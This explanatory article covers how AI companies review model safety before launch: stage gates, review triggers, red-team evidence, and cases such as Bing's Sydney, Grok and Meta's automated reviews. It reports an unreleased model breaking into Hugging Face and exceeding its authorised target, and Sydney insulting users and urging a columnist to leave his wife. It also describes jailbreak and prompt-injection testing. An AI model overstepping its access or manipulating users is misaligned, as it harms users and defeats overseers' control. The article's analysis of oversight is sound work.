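# How AI companies review safety before releasing a product

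## What a stage gate is and the three roles safety can play at one

AI companies review new models and features for safety before releasing them. At a typical review, a team presents test results to a committee or an executive, who decides whether to release the product, delay it, or send it back to its developers for more work. The results come mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The people deciding usually also consider revenue, quality, and competitors' launches. How much a bad safety result counts against these other concerns depends on how the company has designed the review.

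Manufacturers faced a more general version of this problem decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A stage gate is a checkpoint between two stages of development where someone decides whether a project continues. A gatekeeper is the person or group with the authority to make that decision.

### Cooper's model

Robert Cooper, now professor emeritus at McMaster University, coined the term "stage gate" in 1988, after studying how successful teams at leading companies took products from idea to launch. His model starts with a search for ideas, followed by five stages of work: concept, business case, development, testing and validation, and launch. A gate precedes each stage. Spending rises from stage to stage, but so does the quality of the information. Cooper (2026), in *Stage-Gate®*, compares this to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as more cards turn face up.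 Teams loop back within and between stages, so the sequence is less rigid than it looks on a chart. Cooper, who holds the trademark in Canada and Europe, cites a 2010 benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms developing new products used some form of the process, and a later worldwide survey that put the share using it or something similar at about 54%.

Each gate has three parts. The deliverables are what the project team must bring, and the company specifies them in advance. For an AI model, they would include evaluation results, red-team reports and a description of the safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as filters, refusal training or access limits. The criteria are the standards gatekeepers use to judge the project. The output is a decision and a plan that covers budget, people, timetable and the date of the next gate.

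Four decisions are possible at a gate. "Go" sends the project into the next stage, and "kill" ends it. "Recycle" sends it back to redo work from the stage it has just finished. "Hold" pauses it, often because of a staff shortage in ordinary product development. In an AI release, a hold stops the launch until stated conditions are met, such as repairing a filter or repeating a test. A hold is often combined with a recycle so that the repairs can be made.

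Cooper insists that a gate is more than a progress meeting. He contrasts it with the phase reviews that NASA developed in the 1960s, which checked whether a project was ready for its next phase but not whether it still deserved to continue. The same distinction applies to safety. A team can pass a readiness check by finishing its red-teaming, even if the red-teamers found serious failures. At a gate, reviewers also judge the results, and they can stop the launch if the red-teamers got weapons instructions out of the model.

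The standard model has no separate criterion for safety. Stage-Gate, the firm that sells the process, lists six criteria: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, use of the company's core competencies, and financial reward against risk. The risk in the last criterion is mainly financial. Some checklists also require compliance with health, safety and environmental policies before a project can continue, but a company that wants safety to count at its gates has to add it to the criteria itself.

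### The gates an AI model passes

An AI product goes through a recognisable version of the same sequence.

| Gate before | What the gatekeepers decide | Nearest point in Cooper's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to commit computing power and staff to building the model | Gate before development |
| Internal deployment | Whether employees may use the model inside the company | No gate of its own |
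| Limited preview | Whether selected outside users get access | Gate before testing and validation, the stage that includes beta tests |
| General release | Whether the public, or any paying customer, gets access | Gate before launch |
| Later update | Whether a changed model or new feature goes to existing users | A new project, often on a shorter version of the process |

The shorter versions in the last row are an established practice. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) describes a light process for improvements and modifications and an even lighter one for simple customer requests.

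AI development departs from Cooper's model in one important way. In Cooper's model the heaviest spending comes late, so stopping a project early saves most of the money. A large AI model is expensive to train, and that money has been spent by the time the model reaches the gate before general release. Cooper describes ordinary products as hard to stop even before this point. In an article on overcrowded development pipelines, Cooper writes that projects acquire "a life of their own", driven by company politics, executive pressure, enthusiasm and sunk-cost reasoning, and that stopping one halfway through is like trying to halt an express train.

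Companies call the later gates "launch reviews". Google (2026) uses the term for reviews of both frontier models, which are the most capable ones, and applications built on them. A forum at its Google DeepMind laboratory approves the model releases. A single model can therefore pass one launch review as a model and several more inside products. Launch reviews in this sense do not cover decisions to start training or to let employees work with an unreleased model, which may carry their own risks.

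The phrase also has an older meaning in software, which can mislead readers of company documents. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of engineers who act as gatekeepers and sign off launches they judge "safe", meaning robust, scalable and reliable. The team handled up to 70 product and feature launches a week (Kirsch 2017, *Reliable Launches at Scale*), using a common checklist and later a self-service tool. A company can therefore truthfully report that every launch passes a review, even though the review may have had little to do with harm to anyone.

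### Veto, weighted criterion, afterthought

Gate criteria come in two kinds. A must-meet criterion stops the project if the project fails it, whatever the project's other merits. A weighted criterion receives a score, and good scores on other criteria can outweigh a bad one. *Gates Types and Their Components*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, calls a gate "rigid" when a project must pass every necessary criterion, so that missing a single threshold can stop it.

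Suppose a company scores each model from 0 to 10 on revenue, quality and safety, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and releases anything that reaches 6. A model comes to the gate with 9 for revenue, 9 for quality and 2 for safety:

(0.4 × 9) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.3 × 2) = 3.6 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 6.9

With these scores, the model ships, but it would not ship if the company added a must-meet rule requiring a safety score of at least 5.

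Revenue and quality alone bring this model to 6.3, so it would have shipped even with a safety score of zero. A weaker model, with 6 for revenue and 6 for quality, gets only 4.2 from those two and needs a 6 on safety to pass. Weighting therefore gives safety more influence over mediocre products than over the ones the company most wants to sell. A higher pass mark changes this little. Cooper gives an example where the mark is 65 out of 100, and at the equivalent 6.5 the first model would still pass with a safety score of 1.

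A heavier safety weight can replace a must-meet rule only if it is so heavy that the company is hardly balancing safety against other aims. If a model scores a perfect 10 on everything else, a safety score of *s* stops it only when the safety weight exceeds 4 ÷ (10 − *s*). The weight must be above 0.4 to block a model that scores zero on safety, and above two-thirds to block every model that scores 4 or less, as the must-meet rule does when scores are whole numbers. Real committees seldom follow a formula this closely. In the meetings Cooper describes, gatekeepers each fill in a scorecard, see the scores on a screen, and argue about the differences before deciding. But even without numbers, people can let a strong commercial case outweigh a poor safety result, just as they can with a formula.

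These pieces allow a precise statement of the roles.

Safety is a **veto** when it is a must-meet criterion and a gatekeeper can enforce it against everyone pressing for the launch. If the head of product can waive the threshold, safety is only a weighted criterion. The company also has to decide whose judgement counts. If three commercial managers give the model 7 for safety, the head of safety gives it 2, and the company averages the scores, the model gets 5.75 and clears a threshold of 5.

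Safety is a **weighted criterion** when gatekeepers consider it before they decide, but a strong enough case on other grounds can outweigh it. In this role, safety can delay a launch, narrow it, or tip a close decision.

Safety is an **afterthought** when the company considers it only after setting the launch date or after launching. Reviewers may still do useful work, such as adding a filter or a warning, but they can no longer affect whether or when the product launches. Monitoring a product after release doesn't make safety an afterthought if a safety review could also have stopped the launch. Google describes responsible deployment as "not a single event" and extends it from early research to monitoring after launch, and Cooper's model ends with a post-launch review.

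One company can give safety all three roles at once, because the role depends on the risk and the gate. It might veto a product that helps with biological weapons, weigh a product's tendency to flatter users against its appeal, and learn about a minor feature's privacy problems only from complaints.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) shows how engineers can write such differences into software. Its design for testing systems that answer questions from a store of retrieved documents assigns each measure one of three modes. Failing a "block" measure stops the release, failing a "review" measure sends it to a person, and the result of an "observe" measure is recorded but doesn't affect the decision. Failing any of a fixed group of safety measures blocks the release, even if someone has set that measure to "observe" by mistake. One blocked test item blocks the whole run, however good the other results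 are, and missing evidence never counts as a pass. These rules make a must-meet criterion harder to dilute. But a blocked release goes to a human reviewer, so whether safety has a veto depends on what that reviewer may do and who can overrule them.

### Telling the roles apart

A company's written policy seldom settles which role safety plays, since almost any policy will call safety essential. Conduct is a better guide.

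A safety veto depends first on whether anyone outside the launch team can say no. Cooper wants an "outside-the-team group" of experienced people to do the scoring, and *Perspective* (Cooper, 2008) recommends clearly defined gatekeepers with rules of engagement. But being outside the team is not enough for a safety veto. Cooper's gatekeepers are senior managers who control the project's resources, and at the last three gates of a large project they are often the leadership team of the business. They may want the launch as much as anyone on the project.

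A company's record of refusals also helps show which role safety plays. Cooper found that gatekeepers rarely use the kill option, and that many firms never intended to kill projects once they were under way, so the gates had become updates for management. A refusal that the company upheld despite a loss to itself and pressure from above is stronger evidence that safety can block a release than any description of a committee's powers. A refusal that executives overrode suggests that safety is at most a weighted criterion. A record with no refusals is ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody dares to refuse or that teams fix problems before the meeting, knowing that the gatekeeper would.

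Launch dates are also evidence of the role safety plays. If a company delays a launch because of a bad safety test result, safety is more than an afterthought, but the delay alone doesn't show whether safety was a veto or one consideration that outweighed the others in that case. The reason for the delay matters, because companies also postpone launches when they lack computing power or the software has bugs.

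The last sign is whether the review comes before the announcement. Cooper accepts that a company may train its sales force and prepare marketing material while testing continues, provided it has compared the cost of delay with the cost of wasted work if the project is cancelled. The company can discard that material quietly, but once it has publicly announced a release date, rejecting the product would mean an embarrassing reversal. Reviewers who know this will tend to look for reasons to approve it. A review that begins after the announcement is strong evidence that safety had no veto, though an earlier review does not prove that it had one.

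Outsiders can check these signs only in part. They do not attend gate meetings or see the scores, and they rarely see the draft of a report from before its authors softened it. The cases they can see are also a skewed sample. A company that launches a model usually publishes a system card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. If a gatekeeper blocks a model, there is no system card, and the public may never learn that the model existed. Objections that executives overrode also stay hidden unless someone leaks them or a court orders their release.

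Even after a model launches, there may be little public evidence of how its safety review worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the model card that should have documented its testing. A spokesperson said the model had undergone "pre-release testing". That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the statement whether the review could have stopped the launch.

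Published safety frameworks, the policies in which companies link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, help somewhat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades a number of them and quotes one under which a leadership team reads an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, then asks for more testing, requires more mitigations or approves the release. In Cooper's terms, the first two decisions are "recycle" and the third is "go". The same framework also includes a "kill" decision, for a model that reaches a "critical" risk threshold and that the company cannot make safer. The paper gives the company 75% for its decision protocol but calls for more detail on who makes the decisions and when, which are two of the facts outsiders most need to tell whether safety review is a veto or an afterthought. Comparing companies is even harder. *Open Problems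 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to interpret them.

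## Which launches are reviewed and which escape review

Reviewers can stop a launch only if a rule, called a trigger, sends it to them. Some triggers depend on how dangerous a model might be, and others on whether the model is new, what customers will do with it, or how much a live product is changing. Large companies use several triggers at once, often with different reviewers for each. A launch can therefore get an exhaustive review for weapons risks while nobody examines how the product affects its users.

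### The triggers in current policies

Safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, with stricter requirements at Critical. A model reaches High in the first category if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

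- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it
- any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, that makes the earlier reports out of date
- any minor update or distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

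In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

This kind of trigger is partly circular, because OpenAI has to guess what a model can do before deciding whether to run the tests that would measure it, and the guess can be wrong. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring is separate from launch review, but a company that underestimates a model may skip either one. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

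Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first deploying it externally. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To check, staff look at each candidate's size, origin, and general benchmark scores, and may add short automated tests for dangerous capabilities.

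Google compares each candidate with the last version that went through a full assessment, which may be several releases back. This helps keep a series of small changes from escaping review. If five updates in a row each improve a model by 4%, each looks minor compared with the previous version, but together they add up to about 22%. Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk.

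Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing its main safety document, a Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. A public launch triggers a separate risk analysis only if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Staff therefore don't have to repeat an analysis for nearly identical models, and calling a release minor doesn't exempt it from the next report. But a report's cut-off date can fall up to 30 days before publication, so a model launched just after the cut-off might not appear in a report for about seven months. Such a model would still get a system card, and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions in the meantime.

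Laws can set triggers too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Anyone with access to the training records can apply this threshold before running any tests, although the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company assesses the models the Act covers. A trigger can also apply during training, before there is anything to launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

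Microsoft also uses a product's purpose to decide whether it needs review. The company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes "restricted uses", for which its Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits, and "sensitive uses". Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard counted a use as sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. A model that ranks job applicants would meet this definition even if its capabilities were far below a weapons threshold.

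New models and features also trigger reviews at Microsoft. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists as triggers every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. Microsoft also describes taking a memory capability through its sensitive-use process. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about 48 a week, and supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

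The frontier frameworks are much narrower. OpenAI's framework tracks only risks of severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The risks must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. The risk that a chatbot insults its users, or slowly makes them dependent on it, would not meet these criteria. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but whether they include a review that a product must pass before launch depends on rules outside the framework.

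### Bing and the Deployment Safety Board

Even a clear rule about when a launch needs review fails if a team doesn't think its test counts as a launch. This appears to have happened when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment in a product. Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models that had gone through the process.

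In late 2022, Microsoft tested the new technology on some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft first denied this. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft later corrected its account, saying that small tests in Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

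In November 2022, while testing was under way, a user complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. In the replies copied into the post, the chatbot called the user foolish and claimed that nobody would believe a complaint. GPT-4 may not have written these replies, since Microsoft has said that it began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. But the post, which was public before the launch, described the kind of behaviour that made headlines three months later.

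The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the dangers of rushing OpenAI's technology into Bing without more training. Microsoft still announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and within days users were publishing hostile and bizarre conversations with it. In one long exchange, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that it had not fully anticipated people using the chatbot for entertainment. On February 17, it limited users to five turns per session and 50 turns a day.

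It isn't clear that a review in 2022 would have prevented any of this. By Microsoft's account, reviewers did approve the February release, and that version still misbehaved. The stronger lesson is that a rule requiring review before "release" needs to state whether trials on small groups of users count. Software companies run these trials constantly, and engineers see them as a way to gather evidence for a launch decision, but for the users in them the model has already launched. Google's exemption for trusted testers at least addresses the question, and it would be hard to stretch to ordinary search users who had not agreed to test anything.

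OpenAI's independent directors learned of the Indian test, which had missed its review, only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, according to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2025. The directors had just finished a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the test. Hagey also reported that Altman told the board that winter that the joint safety board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found approval for only one.

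A year later, a dispute arose over whether the trigger applied. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. The New Yorker also covered the dispute in an April 2026 investigation of Altman.

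It was reasonable to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed its own review, since it was a new version of a model the board had already reviewed and many policies would not require another review for a modest update. But someone had to judge whether the update was modest, and leaving that judgement to an executive who wants to launch is risky. Whoever decides that a review is unnecessary has, in effect, approved the launch on safety grounds without seeing the evidence. OpenAI's current rule gives unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group instead of the product team, which helps only if the team brings those cases to the group.

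### Changes too small to count

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller reason, saying that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was less intelligent than o3, which was already on the market. At the same time, the company published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

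The argument is sound for weapons risks. If a stronger model is already available with adequate safeguards, a weaker one with similar safeguards is unlikely to make a weapon easier to build. The argument is less convincing for other risks, because a weaker model can still behave worse. After the release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, when further trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than the older GPT-4o did after the same training. This finding concerns a modified model, not the one OpenAI shipped, but OpenAI sells the ability to make such modifications. OpenAI may have reviewed GPT-4.1 internally despite publishing no system card, but the company's choice of which models to call "frontier" can determine how much the public learns about a launch.

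Smaller changes, such as edits to a system prompt, can do more visible damage. A system prompt is the written instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing it takes minutes, requires no training, and leaves the model's abilities the same. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The company said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the code review required for such changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

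Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI had recently instructed it, in a published prompt, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 12, the company blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and was separate from the underlying language model. The update, which had been live for 16 hours, told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users.

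The two failures need different fixes. According to xAI, the May change should have triggered a review but someone evaded it, so the remedy was to make the review technically impossible to bypass. In July, xAI explained the technical cause but did not say whether anyone had reviewed the instructions under the safeguards it promised in May. Either reviewers saw the instructions and the review was too weak, or they never saw them because the trigger for review still missed some changes.

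Neither of the two changes to Grok made it better at anything dangerous, so neither would have met Google's capability-based conditions for a new assessment. A company that wants to catch this kind of failure needs to base its reviews on how a change could alter the model's behaviour, or on how many people the change will reach.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta instead still reviews a wide range of launches but has software handle most of the cases. Its 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before introducing it. Over time, Meta's human assessors also began examining other harms, including risks to children and the spread of false information.

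In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements. Before launching, the team confirms that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, although a team can request it.

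The case for automating reviews is that most product updates are harmless, and engineers come to resent waiting weeks for routine approval. Software also applies the same rules every time and leaves experts free for hard cases. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions.

NPR's documents, however, showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent content. A former executive warned that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, formerly Meta's director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them mainly on how quickly they launch products. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments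 had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

Krieger's objection applies however good the AI system is, because the system's decision depends on the team's answers. A team won't describe a danger it doesn't recognise, and if it is in a hurry, it has a reason not to look for one. A human assessor can ask a follow-up question or talk to another team. The system could be designed to do some further checking too, by reading the code or the planning documents, but a questionnaire alone gives it little information.

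Meta continued with the plan and cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that moving from individual manual reviews to a more automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so the company needed fewer people in some roles. The accuracy assessment is Meta's own. The cuts also make the change harder to reverse, since Meta would have to rebuild the team before returning to manual reviews.

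### Narrow and wide triggers

When the criteria that trigger a review are narrow, some risky launches escape because nobody examines launches that don't meet them. Broad criteria avoid this but can leave reviewers too busy to find many problems. Which problem is worse depends partly on the number of reviewers.

Suppose a company makes 2,500 launches a year, of which 25 have a serious fault, and its reviewers have 2,200 working days between them. Under a narrow trigger for review, they receive 250 launches, including 20 of the faulty ones. They can spend almost nine days on each, and if they find 90% of the faults in those launches, they catch 18. Under a wide trigger, they receive all 2,500 launches and have less than a day for each. If they then find 60% of the faults, they catch 15, three fewer than under the narrow trigger, even though they review every launch. The shorter reviews would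 have to find more than 72% of the faults for the wide trigger to do better.

Companies usually compromise by screening every launch lightly and examining only some closely. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and reserves slower work, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, for cases where its advisory group wants more evidence. It also reuses safeguards it has already tested, so most launches may need little new work. Meta's questionnaire is also a screen, but it relies on the launching team's own description. The quality of the whole system depends on the screen, because a risky launch that passes it looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

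A company can estimate how often the launches its screen lets through have serious faults by fully reviewing a random sample of them. The sample has to be large. If reviewers examine 100 of these launches and find no serious faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The narrow trigger in the example lets through 2,250 launches, so as many as 67 of them could have serious faults.

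## The evidence reviewers see: evaluations and red-team reports

When a launch triggers a review, the reviewers judge it mostly from a file that others have prepared. Companies keep these files confidential, but a system card draws on much of the same testing and gives a fair idea of what reviewers saw. OpenAI's Astra models are a good example because the company and its outside testers published a good deal about them in late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

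### What goes into the file

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model could do if someone misused it. If the model may have reached a danger threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers whether the protections are good enough.

The Capabilities Report starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Choosing the score beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away. The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses, turn its settings up to the maximum and give it the best supporting software they have. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better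 ways to use it.

Test designers also have to keep the answers out of the training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned them from published papers. The test is very small, however, and OpenAI calls it exploratory.

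Other automated tests measure how a model behaves. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff tested the model on conversations modelled on real use, chosen because existing models were handling them badly. The failure rates therefore don't show how often ordinary users would see these problems. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (actions its users or developers did not intend) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

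Reviewers need to know which settings produced a score. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort but tests safety, such as its handling of disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest setting available to users. This choice is reasonable because most use happens at low settings, but a good safety score is then weaker evidence of how safely the model behaves when it reasons for longer.

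If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming. Besides counting successful attacks, a useful red-team report records what the attackers obtained, how much skill and time they needed, and whether they could repeat the attack after a fix. OpenAI's framework lists "success per resources" as one way to judge a safeguard. This makes sense because an attack that takes an expert three weeks is less worrying than one a novice can copy from a forum. Much of the attacking is now automated. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, and retried jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing to check that the fixes still worked.

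The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk, and any notable limits of the information. OpenAI once tested safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but abandoned this approach in 2025 as "flawed". A low score is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because a model that refuses a plainly worded test question may still answer it after a jailbreak. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately.

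The jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, for example, left out the filters that protect the public version, so that reviewers could see how well the model resisted by itself. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that GPT-6 Astra had not just learned to resist the attacker it was trained against. In a harder test, the attacker could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Resistance to it rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

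Companies can also test their safeguards against past incidents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is helpful evidence about one known attack, but designing safeguards is much easier when the designers already know how the attack happened.

Reviewers also see results from outside testers. OpenAI included results on GPT-6 Astra's alignment from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how such work fits into a release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model that differed only in their safeguards. One had no biological safeguards, another was trained to refuse but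 lacked the separate filters, and others had the full protection that customers would get. Comparing these versions showed which layer of safeguards was providing the protection.

The file ends with a summary and a recommendation. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. These ratings depend partly on judgement, since the framework lets the advisory group consider how good the tests were. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating for biology but was not confident of this. After settling the ratings, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower launch. It also considers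 how much risk other companies' models already pose, so the same test results could lead to different advice in different years.

Companies differ widely in how much of this evidence they publish. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, with human and AI scores for comparison, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1. Companies also cover different risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a full assessment of harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025.

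### What a red-team sign-off means

A red-team sign-off is a written statement from the testers about a particular version of a model. It may confirm only that they have finished the agreed tests and reported the results, or it may also state that they find the remaining risk acceptable. A manager who says at a launch meeting that "the red team has signed off" may mean either.

The published frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave approval to someone other than the red team, which has no power to block a release. OpenAI's wording is the plainest. It lists red-teaming among activities "designed to provide additional evidence" about a model's capabilities, and describes independent experts' opinions as "one part of the holistic evidence that SAG [the advisory group] reviews".

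After the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI introduced what the GPT-6 Astra card calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". It also paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards until staff had fixed it. A blocking test has an advantage over a blocking team because nobody has to oppose a launch in person. But somebody still chooses the pass mark and decides whether anyone may waive a failed result.

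There is a reasonable argument for letting red-teamers report faults but not block a release. Good red-teamers can find faults in nearly any model, so a team that blocked every model it broke would block nearly all of them. If the team had a veto, its members might also come under pressure to test less aggressively. The argument against this arrangement is that the team then depends on other people to take its findings seriously, and those people may want the launch to go ahead.

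Reporting a problem is sometimes enough to get it fixed, even when the evaluator has no power over the launch. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Earlier models had refused in the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full protection had refused throughout, so customers might never have encountered the problem, but the fix restored a second layer of defence in case the filters failed.

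### What a clean result proves

Reviewers like to see a test with no failures. How much it proves depends on the number of tests, and the calculation is simple.

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

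(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a product passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 100,000 failures. To bring the bound down to 100 failures, the company would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound only to about 1.6 in 1,000, so a perfect record and a nearly perfect one differ less than they appear to in a summary.

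In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in "0% of cases". A fall from 48% to zero is a real improvement for almost any number of test cases, but some risk may remain, since even zero failures in 1,000 cases would be consistent with a true failure rate of 0.3%.

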